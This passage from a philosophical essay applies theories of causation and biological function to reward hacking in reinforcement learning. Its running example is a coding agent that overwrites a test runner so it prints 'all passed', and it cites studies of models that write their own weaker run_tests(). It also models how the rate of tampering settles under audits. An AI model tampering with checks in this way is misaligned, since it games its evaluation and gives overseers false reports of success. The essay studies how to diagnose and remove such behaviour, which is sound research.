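2. For some set $W$ of other variables, changing $X$ while keeping $W$ at its actual values prevents the outcome:

$$M \models [\,W \leftarrow w,\; X \leftarrow x'\,]\,\neg\varphi$$

3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Here $M$ is the model, $w$ stands for the values that $W$ actually had, and $x'$ stands for alternative values of $X$. When the smallest set that works has several members, each member is only part of a cause.

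Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give an example of what holding $W$ fixed achieves. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so her gender fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan had she been a man. This identifies her gender as the cause, and no similar step identifies her credit, which the bank never checked.

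The most basic model of the training run has a variable $C$ for corrupted reward, a variable $O$ for ordinary reward, and one equation:

$$E = C \lor O$$

This means that B is common at the end if at least one source is present. In the original run both were. Changing $C$ to 0 leaves $E$ at 1. Holding $O$ fixed doesn't help, because the definition only allows holding it at its actual value of 1, which is enough to keep $E$ at 1. Only changing both prevents the outcome, so the cause is the pair, and corrupted reward is part of it. Other accounts accept more causes. Christopher Hitchcock's treatment of symmetric overdetermination allows variables to take values they did not actually have. Setting $O$ to 0 makes $E$ depend on $C$, so on that account each source is a cause in its own right.

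This model contains exactly the information that the four retraining results provide, and it is identical for all three histories. A log of the original run allows a more detailed model. Let $m_C$ and $m_O$ be the distances that corrupted and ordinary reward moved $\theta$, so that

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = -2 + m_C + m_O$$

When corrupted reward came first, $m_C$ was 5.46 and $m_O$ was 0.92. Removing corrupted reward while holding $m_O$ at 0.92 leaves $\theta$ at −1.08 and $p$ at 0.25. B is then no longer common, so corrupted reward by itself is a cause of B's being common. Removing ordinary reward while holding $m_C$ at 5.46 leaves $p$ at 0.970. B is still common, so ordinary reward is neither a cause of B's being common nor part of one. When ordinary reward came first, the results are reversed, and ordinary reward is the cause.

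Actually retraining without corrupted reward gives a different result because $m_O$ is not held fixed. Ordinary reward then acts on an unsaturated policy and moves $\theta$ by 5.46 instead of 0.92. Halpern's definition excludes this extra movement, which never happened in the original run, just as it excludes the credit check that Alice never had.

In the alternating history, each source moved $\theta$ by 3.19. Removing one source and holding the other's movement fixed gives $p=0.77$, which is below the 90% threshold for "common". In the detailed model, each source is therefore a full cause, whereas in the basic model it was only part of one. This result depends on the threshold, because at 75% each source would again be only part of a cause.

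There is no agreement on how much detail a causal model should have. Halpern and Hitchcock propose that a model's verdict should stay the same when more variables are added. The basic model's verdicts change when variables are added, which is a reason to distrust any conclusion about causes that rests only on the retraining results.

### Dependence and production

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in "Two Concepts of Causation" (2004) that the disputes persist because people use the word "cause" for two different relations, dependence and production. One event produces another when it brings it about through an actual process, whether or not a backup existed. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. An effect can also depend on something that does not produce it. If a gardener fails to water some flowers and they die, their death depends on his failure,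 but no process runs from a watering that never happened.

Training contains both kinds of cause. The developers left the test runner writable. If they had locked it, the coding agent could not have overwritten it, so the spread of overwriting depends on their omission. But the updates that changed the agent's parameters took rewarded episodes as input, not the omission.

Outside physics, it is often hard to say what production consists of. Some philosophers have suggested a transfer of energy, but Collins and colleagues reply that this does not usefully explain how Suzy's kiss makes Billy blush. Training offers a better candidate, since every change in the parameters comes from an update based on particular episodes. By that measure, when one source came first, it produced nearly all of the rise in $p$, and when the sources alternated, each produced half.

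In a related proposal from 1986, Lewis suggested that a process should count as causal if it is just like one in which the effect depends on the cause, even when a backup removes that dependence. Suzy's throw qualifies because the effect would depend on the same throw if Billy were absent. Corrupted reward qualifies when it came first, because those 50 units unfold exactly as they do in the run that contains nothing else. The proposal is less useful for the alternating history, where each source acts on a policy that the other has already changed, so neither follows the course it follows alone.

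That entanglement is a problem for production too. If the baseline tracks the agent's recent average reward, successes in the repair assignments reduce the weight of later successes in the programming assignments. One can still identify the updates that each episode produced, but the size of those updates depends partly on the other source.

### Does a slightly different effect restore dependence?

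A defender of dependence might reply that the backup would not have produced the same effect. Without corrupted reward, $p$ would have been 0.970, not 0.988. If the effect is B's exact frequency, then it did depend on corrupted reward. Philosophers call an effect "fragile" when even a small change in its timing or manner would make it a different event.

We ordinarily use looser standards than this for what counts as the same event. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, repeats Lewis's observation that a seminar talk can be postponed without becoming a different talk. Likewise, a developer who asks why the agent overwrites test runners is not usually asking why the tendency has the exact strength it does.

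The more serious problem is that fragile effects have far too many causes. Lewis's example is a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. The victim eats pudding, drinks the poison and dies a slow death. Without the pudding he would have died faster, so that exact death would not have occurred, and the pudding counts as a cause of it. Now suppose a software fault discards 10 of the 100 units of training, and B ends at 0.986 instead of 0.988. That exact value depends on the fault, so the fault would count as a cause of B's high frequency, even though it only lowered that frequency. So would anything else that shifts the result slightly, such as the random seed or the order of the problems.

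Fragility also fails to distinguish the three histories, because removing either source changes the final value by the same amount in all of them. This reply therefore counts corrupted reward as equally a cause whether it arrived late and added almost nothing to that value or arrived first and produced most of it.

In some cases, removing the cause wouldn't make even a small difference to the effect. Collins and colleagues describe two signals on their way to a neuron. One slows the other, arrives first and makes the neuron fire. Without this interference, the slower signal would have arrived at the moment the faster one did, so nothing about the firing, including its timing, depends on the signal that caused it. Early stopping can have the same effect in training. Suppose the developers end the run when the average reward reaches 0.95, which takes 36 units. If corrupted reward comes first,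 the run ends before the agent sees a repair assignment, so only corrupted reward has reinforced B. If they retrain without corrupted reward, ordinary reward raises $p$ to 0.95 in the same 36 units, and the finished policy is identical.

Lewis kept part of the idea in a theory he published in 2000. It treats c as a cause of e if small alterations to c would alter whether, when or how e happens. Altering Suzy's throw alters the shattering, but similar alterations to Billy's throw usually don't. This theory doesn't distinguish the sources of reward in the training illustration either. Only the total amount of training affects $\theta$, so one more unit of either corrupted or ordinary reward raises the final $p$ by about 0.00015, whichever came first.

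### Where the theories disagree

The table gives each theory's verdict on whether corrupted reward caused B to be common. For ordinary reward, exchange the two outer columns.

| Theory | Corrupted reward first | Alternating | Ordinary reward first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | No | No | No |
| Dependence with a fragile effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis's chains, without exact states as links | Yes | Yes | No |
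| Wright's test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halpern's definition, basic model | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Part of a cause |
| Halpern's definition, detailed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Production | Yes, 98% of the rise | Yes, half of the rise | Only the last 0.018 |

If corrupted reward came first, it is a cause under every theory that uses information from the original run. Where the verdicts are the same across a row, the theory or model uses only what happens when developers remove a source and retrain.

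The four noes in the last column are open to dispute. When corrupted reward came second, it still changed the policy slightly. Dyrkolbotn thinks any line between a cause and a mere contribution will be arbitrary. If one person gives a victim a full lethal dose and another gives 1% of one, most people would deny that the smaller dose caused the death, but they would hesitate if it were 99%. He prefers to count every contribution, and to treat a possible cause as preempted only when there is independent evidence of preemption. A training log can provide such evidence if it shows that B was already near its ceiling when corrupted reward arrived.

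Wright also rejects the approach of Lewis, Halpern and Pearl, who think every cause must pass some counterfactual test, however indirect. Beckers argues that the two sides are closer than they look, because structural equations can express Wright's test. He proposes a definition that adds a weak difference-making condition to that test. An earlier, stronger version of the condition, which he developed with Joost Vennekens, gave the wrong answers in standard cases of preemption.

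Robert Northcott argued in 2021 that preemption does not undermine the identification of causation with dependence. He had earlier defended a contrastive account, on which causal claims take the form "this rather than that caused one outcome rather than another." In those terms, the presence of both sources in training rather than neither caused $p$ to be 0.988 rather than 0.119. The presence of corrupted reward rather than its absence caused $p$ to be 0.988 rather than 0.970. A developer who wants to know whether cleaning up the reward will get rid of B needs the second claim.

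A defender of dependence can distinguish the histories by asking about earlier effects. Where corrupted reward came first, $p$ at 50 units was 0.970, and it would have been 0.119 without corrupted reward. Where ordinary reward came first, removing corrupted reward changes nothing at 50 units. Developers could check this by saving copies of the policy at intervals during both runs, keeping each assignment in its original place in the schedule, and comparing the copies at matching points. The removal test compares only the finished policies, after the backup reward has had 50 units to raise $p$.

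## Can corrupting reward be a behavior's function if ordinary reward would have kept it anyway?

Most theories of causation allow corrupted reward to be a cause of B even if ordinary reward would have made B common without it. But a cause of a behavior isn't necessarily its function. The developers' failure to lock the test runner also helped cause the overwriting, but that omission isn't the overwriting's function. A function is an effect of the behavior, and the selected-effects theory adds that the behavior is there because of that effect. Whether the removal test works depends largely on what "because" means.

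### What "because" requires

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright (not Richard Wright, the legal scholar) proposed a forerunner of the theory. He held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Later philosophers gave more detailed definitions. In *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues compare several of these and criticize their proponents for paying little attention to how much of a thing's presence its effect must explain.

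Two of the definitions use strong causal language. For Ruth Millikan, a trait exists because earlier instances of it performed the function. For Karen Neander, the effect must have caused natural selection to favor the genes behind the trait. Neither definition specifies how large the effect's influence must have been. Peter Godfrey-Smith requires only that past success through the effect be one reason why the trait exists now. Paul Griffiths, one of Christie's coauthors, gives the weakest definition. As Christie and coauthors read it, an effect is a function if leaving it out of a model would make the model worse at predicting how selection went.

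On Griffiths's version, corrupting reward clearly counts as a function of B in the training history where corrupted reward came first. A model that left out corrupted reward would predict B in 11.9% of attempts halfway through the run, when the true figure was 97%. Its prediction would still be off by 0.018 at the end, and the definition is weak enough that even this difference suffices.

Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, sorts such definitions into a strong theory and a weak one. Both require that the trait is hereditary and that it contributed to the fitness of past organisms by producing the effect. The strong theory adds that selection favored the trait for that effect, which means that the trait had actual rivals in a shared environment and that its bearers did better than the rivals' bearers at least partly because of the effect. The weak theory doesn't require rivals.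 On Garson's version, a trait can gain a function through differential retention as well as differential reproduction. This makes the theory easier to apply to learning, but it also leaves open how large the contribution must be.

None of these definitions states that the trait would have disappeared without the effect. Christie and colleagues combine them into a single definition with four conditions. Restated for training, these are:

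1. The policy sometimes performed the behavior and sometimes did something else.
2. The behavior produced the effect more often than the alternative did.
3. On some occasions, producing the effect earned more than the alternative would have earned.
4. This advantage influenced how common the behavior is now.

The third condition is a counterfactual about single occasions. In every programming assignment in all three histories, B earned 1 and leaving the files alone would have earned 0. The removal test uses a different counterfactual, about whether B would have become common if no programming assignment had ever rewarded a false pass. B can have had an advantage in every programming assignment even if it would have become common without those rewards.

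### Two functions for one behavior

As Garson points out, a trait can have more than one function, because selection can favor it for more than one effect. B is an easy case, since training strengthened it in repair assignments because it produced a working runner, and in programming assignments because it produced a false pass. The removal test shows at most that the repair assignments could have kept B by themselves, which is no reason to deny that producing a false pass is also one of its functions.

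The two functions conflict because one is to repair the runner and the other is to break it. Garson accepts such conflicts when a trait has undergone more than one selection process. Evolution may have given the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, while learning gives it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. B acquired both functions in a single process, though in different assignments, and their conflict doesn't seem any more objectionable.

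One could avoid the conflict by saying that B's function is to produce reward, but then every behavior that reinforcement learning strengthens would have the same function. Garson writes that this is another way to explain a rewarded behavior. B would have one function, which it could perform by producing either corrupted or ordinary reward. Every adaptation could similarly be said to be for reproducing, but biologists usually name the specific way the trait helped.

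In Millikan's theory, a trait performs its function "Normally" only if it produces the effect in the way it did historically. Christie and colleagues illustrate this with the male fairy wren, whose blue head attracts females. If an aviary owner picks out the bluest males for breeding, the blue head still leads to mating, but through the owner's choice rather than by attracting females, so it is not performing its function in Millikan's sense. B has historically led to reward by two routes, and each can support its own function.

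Selection preserves some features that have no function. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* a property. Buller's example is the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Bears with such coats did better because the warmth helped them survive, so there was selection *for* warm coats but only selection *of* heavy ones.

This distinction creates a problem for the removal test that is unrelated to backup causes. Suppose the coding agent has a routine in which it reads the tests, overwrites the runner, and then writes its function. Reading the tests makes the function correct more often. The developers retrain the agent, giving only the reward an intact runner would have given. Ordinary reward now strengthens the whole routine, because the algorithm gives every action in an episode the same weight, and overwriting becomes common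 again. If the agent seldom reads the tests without overwriting the runner, or the reverse, the algorithm may take a long time to separate the two.

In that second run, training selected for reading the tests, and overwriting was only carried along with it. In the first run, whenever the code was wrong, the false verdict earned the reward. Corrupting reward is therefore the only thing training ever selected overwriting for. Because overwriting still survives when corrupted reward is removed, the removal test would wrongly deny that corrupting reward is its function.

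The same distinction also keeps us from finding functions where there are none. Buller stresses that rivals have to face the same conditions. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair bolted to the floor, their strength doesn't explain the difference. Likewise, an agent that tampers mostly on easy problems will earn more when it tampers than when it doesn't, even if the tampering adds nothing to its reward.

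### The case against the removal test

A behavior's selected-effect function depends on the selection that actually took place, even if another source of reward would have produced the same behavior. So if a behavior survives when developers remove one source of reward, that source may still have helped select it.

Millikan's and Neander's wording arguably permits a defender of the test to read "because" as dependence, but B would then have no function at all, since it survives the removal of either reward. Suppose zebra stripes had also kept zebras cool, and either benefit alone would have spread them. Biologists would hardly conclude that the stripes had no function.

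The defender might answer that B does depend on the two sources together, so B's function is to earn one kind of reward or the other. This is the broad description again, and it is true, but a developer can't use it to find out whether false passes helped make the agent overwrite runners.

A better objection is that tampering is the wrong kind of effect to be a function. Buller discusses the segregation distorter gene in fruit flies, which disables sperm carrying the other version of the gene. A male with one copy passes it on in 95–99% of his functional sperm. Disrupting sperm production explains why the gene persists, but biologists don't call that its function, because it harms the fly. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires a functional trait to contribute to the fitness of the larger system that contains it.

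Overwriting a test runner looks much like this, since it spreads by subverting the process meant to evaluate it. Whether Godfrey-Smith's requirement excludes it depends on what counts as fitness for a policy. If fitness means doing the intended task well, tampering contributes nothing and can't have a function. If it means getting the reward that the update rule responds to, tampering contributes as much as honest work does. The second reading fits training better, because the update depends only on observed reward. On the first reading, corrupting reward couldn't be a function even when corrupted reward is the only source, so that reading doesn't support the removal test, which is meant to distinguish such cases from others.

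### Corrupted reward that arrives late

A behavior that survives the removal of corrupted reward may still have the function of corrupting reward, but it doesn't follow that corrupted reward always confers that function. In the history where ordinary reward came first, corrupted reward added only 0.018.

In an extreme version, the developers train with GRPO, and the agent performs B in every response of every group by the time the programming assignments begin. Uniform groups give no updates, so the agent collects a lot of corrupted reward, but none of it selects anything. On Buller's strong theory, that is because B has no rivals left to be selected against.

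His weak theory doesn't require a trait to have had rivals. An organism's trait has to be passed on in each generation, and an effect can help with that even if every organism has the trait. Network parameters, however, stay the same until an update changes them, so corrupted reward that causes no update hasn't helped to retain B, even in the weak sense. In this case, corrupting reward isn't B's function on any of the accounts.

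The ordinary version, with its extra 0.018, is harder to judge. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith both tie functions to recent selection, so a trait can lose its original function when selection stops favoring it for that effect. If "recent" means the second half of training, B's function oddly depends only on which reward came second. Its function is corrupting reward when ordinary reward came first, even though nearly all of the rise came from repairs, and repairing runners when corrupted reward came first. Treating the whole run as recent seems more sensible for a policy that has just finished training. Christie and colleagues note that philosophers have argued at length about what "recent" should mean.

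Late reward can also matter by preventing a decline. Suppose the agent does all its repairs first, bringing B to 0.970, and the developers then impose a penalty of 1 for editing the runner's files during programming assignments. A false pass earns 1, so B's net reward is 0, the same as for leaving the files alone, and B stays at 0.970. Without the false pass, B's net reward would be −1, and 50 units of training would reverse the earlier learning and return B to 0.119.

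Here corrupted reward never made B more common, but B would have almost vanished without it. Okasha (2022) argues in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* that maintaining a trait should count as selection for it, whether or not the trait ever spread for that reason. His example is an aggressive type of finch that persists at a stable frequency because aggression wins nest sites. On his view, preventing B's decline is enough to make corrupting reward one of B's functions.

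Okasha supports this by saying that selection would quickly eliminate the aggressive type if it stopped winning nest sites. This claim about dependence is the closest any of these arguments comes to the removal test. It holds for B in the example as described. But if an equal number of repair assignments had continued alongside the programming assignments, their reward would have offset the penalty without any false passes, and B would have stayed at 0.970. The claim would then be false, even though the false passes would still have offset the penalty every time the agent tampered. Okasha uses the claim to show that selection is maintaining the trait, and his argument doesn't require it to be part of the definition of a function.

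### When selection favors a behavior only some of the time

In the two-source illustration, B always earned at least as much as the alternative. Christie and colleagues' main objection is that a selected-effect function leaves out much of what explains a trait that selection favors in some circumstances and opposes in others.

Their example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed birds fight for nest holes and usually beat black-headed birds, which put more effort into raising their young. When red-headed birds become common, however, they mostly fight each other. The standard model of such contests is the Hawk-Dove game. If the prize is worth $V$ and losing a fight costs $C$, with $C$ greater than $V$, the two types do equally well when the aggressive share of the population is

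$$p = \frac{V}{C}$$

In the wild, about one bird in four is red-headed. According to the theory, the function of their aggression is to defeat rivals, but this doesn't explain why the share is a quarter or why both types persist. An explanation of both facts must also include the circumstances in which aggression does badly.

Training can work in the same way. Suppose the agent overwrites the runner in a share $p$ of its attempts, and the developers audit more often as tampering spreads, so that they also audit a share $p$ of attempts. An audited overwrite earns 0 and an unaudited one earns 1, so overwriting earns $1-p$ on average. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, so they earn 0.3 on average. Overwriting earns more than honest attempts when $p$ is below 0.7 and less when it is above, so the share of overwrites settles at 70%. The false passes are part of the reason for that rate,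 but predicting it also requires knowing about the audits.

Christie and colleagues accept that the theory works when a trait's advantage shrinks as it spreads but never disappears. The two-source illustration is such a case, so their objection doesn't undermine B's functions there. It would, however, apply to many real training runs in which developers respond to what the agent does.

The journal that published their paper also carried eight commentaries on it, which Matthewson and Lean introduce in *Function, explanation, and other biological concerns*. Okasha replies that a function is only part of the explanation, even in simple cases. A full account of zebra stripes would also need the ancestral population, the genetics and the available alternatives. He cares that the complete history of selection determines the function, but he doesn't think we need to be able to infer the history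 from the function, because different histories can give a trait the same function.

That reply suits learned behavior well because it makes B's function depend on what happened in the original training run, even when retraining can't show what happened.

Okasha also points out that some animals inherit a probability of acting aggressively, not the aggressive act itself. An animal might then fight although none of its direct ancestors did, and on the usual definitions its fighting would have no function. He proposes looking for its function in what fighting did across the whole ancestral population. A policy likewise stores a probability, so it makes sense to look for the function of a particular overwriting in all the episodes that shaped that probability.

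Okasha concedes more in cases where selection never reaches a stable state. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, so their frequencies cycle. The theory gives each type's strategy a function, because each was once advantageous. Okasha thinks this is wrong, since most of the lizards at any given time have a strategy that selection is acting against. If audits lagged well behind tampering, overwriting could rise and fall in a similar way. During a fall, it would be misleading to say that the agent overwrites runners because false passes earn reward.

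Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, agrees that functions were never meant to be complete explanations but thinks a serious problem remains. If a trait's harmful effects explain its frequency as well as its helpful ones do, why should only the helpful ones count as functions? Dewey points out that answering "because only helpful effects could plausibly be functions" assumes that functions deserve special attention. Neander's reply was that healthy functioning is uniform enough for biologists to generalize about, while the ways of going wrong are endless. Dewey thinks this also assumes that helpful effects are the relevant ones.

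Shea (2022), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, has a more specific reason for focusing on success. He wants to explain what an animal's internal states represent, so he needs to know which outcomes natural selection or learning stabilized and what conditions made them possible. He doesn't need a complete explanation of a trait's frequency. Dewey responds that this would justify focusing on success only for the small share of functions that involve representation.

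Developers have their own reason to single out helpful effects, because they want to know which rewards strengthened a behavior and may have given some of those rewards by mistake. This makes it reasonable to ask about helpful effects, but the answer depends on the training history, not on what the developers want. The answer also doesn't fully explain how common the behavior is.

### How much contribution is enough?

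The definitions allow different rules for when a behavior is tampering by function. Corrupting reward might count as a function if it contributed at all to making the behavior common, if it contributed the most, or only if the behavior depended on it. The table applies these rules to the cases above. "Dependence" means that B would have ended below 90% without corrupted reward.

| Case | Any contribution | Largest contribution | Dependence |
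|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted reward first | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sources alternating | Yes | Tie | No |
| Ordinary reward first | Yes, by 0.018 | No | No |
| Corrupted reward caused no updates | No | No | No |
| Corrupted reward only offset a penalty | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last row, corrupted reward contributed less than the earlier repairs but was still needed to maintain B. Near saturation, a given reward moves $\theta$ very little. Over 50 units, the penalty lowered $\theta$ by about 1.48 and corrupted reward raised it by the same amount, while the earlier repairs had raised it by 5.46. Without corrupted reward, $\theta$ would have started to fall, each step making the next one larger for most of the way, and B would have returned to its starting level. The size of a contribution therefore doesn't determine whether it is needed.

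Counting any contribution as enough for a function fits the published definitions best, and any threshold above zero would be arbitrary. The obvious objection is that this rule is too generous. Christie and colleagues describe traits that spread mostly by luck and only slightly because of some useful effect, which is still a function on Griffiths's definition. They also joke that if any relevance to a trait's survival is enough, stethoscopes have saved enough lives to give the heart's thumping a function.

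Sober's distinction removes some of the unwanted cases in training. An agent's habit of starting each file with a comment may get credit in corrupted episodes, but the comments don't produce the false verdict, so there is no selection for them. The remaining cases differ in degree. John Matthewson has suggested that functions come in degrees, and something similar would help here. If corrupting reward accounts for 2% of B's rise, we can say that B has the function of corrupting reward as long as we also give the figure, because the claim alone would be misleading.

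The largest-contribution rule gives a single answer, but none of the definitions requires one. Neander wrote of "the/a" function to allow for several, and Garson gives the example of the ruff, a wading bird in which about 1% of males look like females. Selection keeps this type rare, but its features still have functions. The rule's answer also depends on how we group the effects, even when the training is the same. Suppose corrupted reward supplied 40% of a behavior's rise and three kinds of honest assignment supplied 20% each. Corrupting reward is the largest contributor if we count the honest assignments separately, but not if we add them together.

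Dependence is the worst of the three rules for assigning functions, because it leaves B with neither of its two functions whenever either source alone would have been enough to keep it.

### What a behavior is for and what would cure it

Dependence is the right thing to measure when developers want to get rid of the behavior. The removal test retrains the agent without corrupted reward, so it directly tests whether repairing the reward process and retraining would stop the agent from performing B. In all three histories B would remain, even where corrupted reward produced most of its rise.

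Whether a behavior would persist without corrupted reward does not settle whether its function is to corrupt reward. A behavior can even depend on corrupted reward without having that function. Suppose corrupted reward taught an agent to find the runner's files, which it did at first only to read the expected answers. Later, in repair assignments, the agent uses this skill to replace broken runners, and only ordinary reward reinforces the replacing. If the developers remove the corrupted reward, the agent never learns to find the files, so it never replaces a runner. Replacing runners therefore depends on corrupted reward, even though corrupting reward was never its function.

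Knowing the function has a different use, which is to help a developer decide what else in the training setup to check. Shea separates the function of a behavior from its success conditions, the circumstances that held when the behavior brought a benefit. The red-headed finch's aggression has the function of winning nest sites, and its success condition is a resident bird that gives way without a serious fight. The success condition for B's repairing function is a runner that was actually broken, while for its tampering function it is a reward that depends only on what the runner prints. A developer who relied on the removal test alone would conclude that B's function was to repair broken runners, and might never check what else in the training setup gives reward based on a printed verdict.

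## Which episodes count as corrupted, and what should change when they are taken out?

Running the removal test requires deciding which episodes are corrupted, what to do with them, and whether the retrained agent should learn from the old data or gather its own. These choices can reverse the result. For example, in the coding agent's 100 episodes of overwriting, the code was wrong in 60 and correct in 40.

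### Which episodes are hacks?

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to exploit flaws in how their answers were graded. They counted a response as a hack if it earned the training reward but would fail without the flaw. By this rule, the coding agent hacked in 60 episodes. In the other 40, the reward was overdetermined, since the code was correct and would have earned it anyway.

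*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used a stricter rule in an environment much like the coding agent's. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. If the model writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version, and passing it earns the same reward as passing the real tests. Deng and colleagues call the model's version harmful if it passes a placeholder solution that just returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is strictly weaker than the real tests. They count any response with a harmful run_tests() as a hack, even if its code works, because they take writing such a function as a sign of intent. The coding agent's script prints "all passed" whatever the code does, so by this rule all 100 episodes are hacks.

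Episodes that qualify for both corrupted and ordinary reward can be fairly common. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier write-up of the experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, reports that models trained with this loophole hacked in about 79% of their responses to test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but also wrote their own evaluation function. The two rules would therefore differ on about one in seven of the responses in which the model tried to replace the tests.

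Deng and colleagues' rule also covers attempts that fail. Suppose the coding agent's replacement script crashes and its code is wrong, so the reward is 0. With a baseline of 0.3, the episode has a weight of −0.3, so training on it makes overwriting less likely. If the developers delete the episode as a hack, they remove some of the training pressure against overwriting.

A rule for deciding which episodes count as corrupted can also leave undeserved reward in place. In a second environment, Deng and colleagues gave full reward for passing a few examples printed in the prompt. Passing them isn't tampering in the narrow sense, because the check works as written. They count a response as a hack only if it passes all the examples and none of the hidden tests. So a flawed algorithm that passes all the examples and a few hidden tests gets full reward without counting as a hack.

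Saying that a response "would fail" without the flaw can mean two things. When the grader was faulty, Wang and colleagues graded the same response again with a sound one. When the prompt leaked the answer, they replaced it with a wrong answer and had the model respond again. These methods can give different results for the coding agent. Suppose it stops working on a function once it has overwritten the runner, but would have finished the function if the runner had been locked. The code it submitted fails the original tests, but a fresh attempt with a locked runner might succeed. For a question about selection, it makes more sense to grade the original response, because training strengthened the actions in that response.

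### Deleting, zeroing and substituting

After labeling the corrupted episodes, developers can delete them, set their rewards to 0, or substitute the rewards that an intact runner would have given. To compare these options, we can treat overwriting as a single choice with probability $p$, starting at 0.119 as in the earlier illustration. We assume the code is correct in 40% of the episodes with overwriting and 30% of those without, perhaps because the agent reads the tests before overwriting the runner. The baseline stays at 0.3.

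Episodes without overwriting then earn the baseline on average and cause no expected change. The parameter $\theta$ changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ times the average weight of the overwriting episodes, where a deleted episode has weight 0. In the original run that average is +0.7, and $p$ reaches 0.981 after 100 units of training. The table shows the average weight and the final $p$ after each kind of removal.

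| Change | Applied to the 60% with wrong code | Applied to all overwriting episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the episodes | +0.28, p = 0.922 | 0, p = 0.119 |
| Set their reward to 0 | +0.10, p = 0.423 | −0.30, p = 0.028 |
| Substitute the intact runner's reward | +0.10, p = 0.423 | +0.10, p = 0.423 |

If the developers delete every overwriting episode, they also delete the ordinary reward in the episodes that earned both kinds. The agent then has no data from which to learn to overwrite, so the behavior can't become common, whatever used to reward it. The developers would probably conclude that overwriting depended on corrupted reward, but this version of the test would almost certainly give the same result even if ordinary reward alone could have reinforced it.

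Deleting only the episodes with wrong code has the opposite bias. An intact runner would have failed that code, giving each episode a weight of −0.3. Deleting these episodes removes the failures and keeps the successes, so overwriting looks better than it would have with an intact runner. This may partly explain why doubly rewarded responses became more common when *Steering RL Training* screened out plain hacks.

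Setting the reward to 0 in every episode with overwriting also takes away reward that the agent earned with correct code. This in effect penalizes overwriting, because leaving the runner alone still earns 0.3 on average. An explicit penalty may be a good way to get rid of overwriting, but it has the same drawback when used as a test, because a behavior that disappears under a penalty may not have depended on corrupted reward.

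Substitution gives the same result under both labels, because an episode that corrupted and ordinary reward would both reinforce keeps its reward of 1. So the developers don't need to agree about those episodes, as long as they find all the undeserved passes. Of the three methods, substitution comes closest to what the removal test is meant to measure. But it requires a sound way to grade the old responses, which may not exist for tasks harder to check than programming problems.

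With GRPO, changing one response's reward also changes the weights of the other responses in its group, because it changes the group average. The version that Deng and colleagues describe also divides each weight by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one response that overwrites the runner and has wrong code, one honest success and two honest failures. The first two have weights of +1 and the failures have −1. If the developers set the overwriting response's reward to 0, the honest success's weight rises to +1.73 and the other three responses get −0.58. If they delete that response before calculating the average, the honest success gets +1.41 and the failures get −0.71. Both changes remove the corrupted reward, but they also reinforce the honest success more than the original training did.

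The developers also have to decide how far back in training to restart. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a model that learned to hack from supervised examples before reinforcement learning began. Penalties during reinforcement learning reduced the hacking. When the researchers instead deleted the hacking examples from the supervised data and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout. Restarting only the reinforcement learning would have left that earlier source of the behavior in place.

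### Removing an experience or only its penalty

An agent can learn something from an experience apart from the reward attached to it. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, separated the effect of the experience from the effect of its reward for a simulated self-driving car. The car learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Each update moves one estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state.

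The researchers recorded every update and picked out the "bad experiences," such as collisions, leaving the road and failing to yield to a pedestrian, each of which carried a penalty in the driving tasks. They then rebuilt the table from the same record in three ways. FULL applies every update, SKIP leaves out the updates from bad experiences, and NEUTRALIZE keeps those updates but removes the penalty. The penalties are for driving badly and are not corrupted rewards, but SKIP is a form of deletion and NEUTRALIZE a form of substitution.

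In one stage of training, a loop of road with four right turns, FULL reached the goal from all 40 test starts, SKIP from 27 and NEUTRALIZE from 9. In a stage with a pedestrian, the figures were 34, 32 and 10. On the full task, FULL succeeded from 33 starts and the other two from none. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that the penalties deter the car from the penalized actions. If an experience stays in the record without its penalty, the car may still get credit for the distance it covered while driving badly.

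SKIP can also do more damage than NEUTRALIZE. In a simple cliff-walking task, FULL learns a value of −109.17 for stepping right from the start, which leads over the edge. SKIP leaves this value at its initial 0, and the agent keeps falling until time runs out. The NEUTRALIZE agent still moves up, away from the cliff. In another task, falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0, so NEUTRALIZE changes nothing, but SKIP reduces the success rate from 11.0% to 7.5%.

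One driving decision shows how the two effects add up. In episode 435, the car drove straight on at a junction and left the road. After training, it preferred to brake and steer left there, by a margin of 6.14 in estimated value. If the researchers skip that experience, the margin is −1.49 and the car drives straight on. If they remove only the penalty, the margin is 0.48 and the car still turns. The penalty therefore accounts for 5.66 of the total change of 7.63, and the rest of the experience, including the fact that it ended the episode, accounts for 1.97.

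These calculations are exact because the researchers reuse the recorded data. As they acknowledge, the method doesn't model how a car that had learned something different would have explored, or when its teacher would have stepped in.

### Replay and recollection

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls this kind of calculation "replay". Replay changes one update and then trains the altered learner on exactly the data the original learner collected. Rege contrasts it with "recollection", which makes the same change but then lets the altered learner act and collect its own data. The removal test uses recollection on a large scale, since it changes many updates and the retrained agent produces new episodes.

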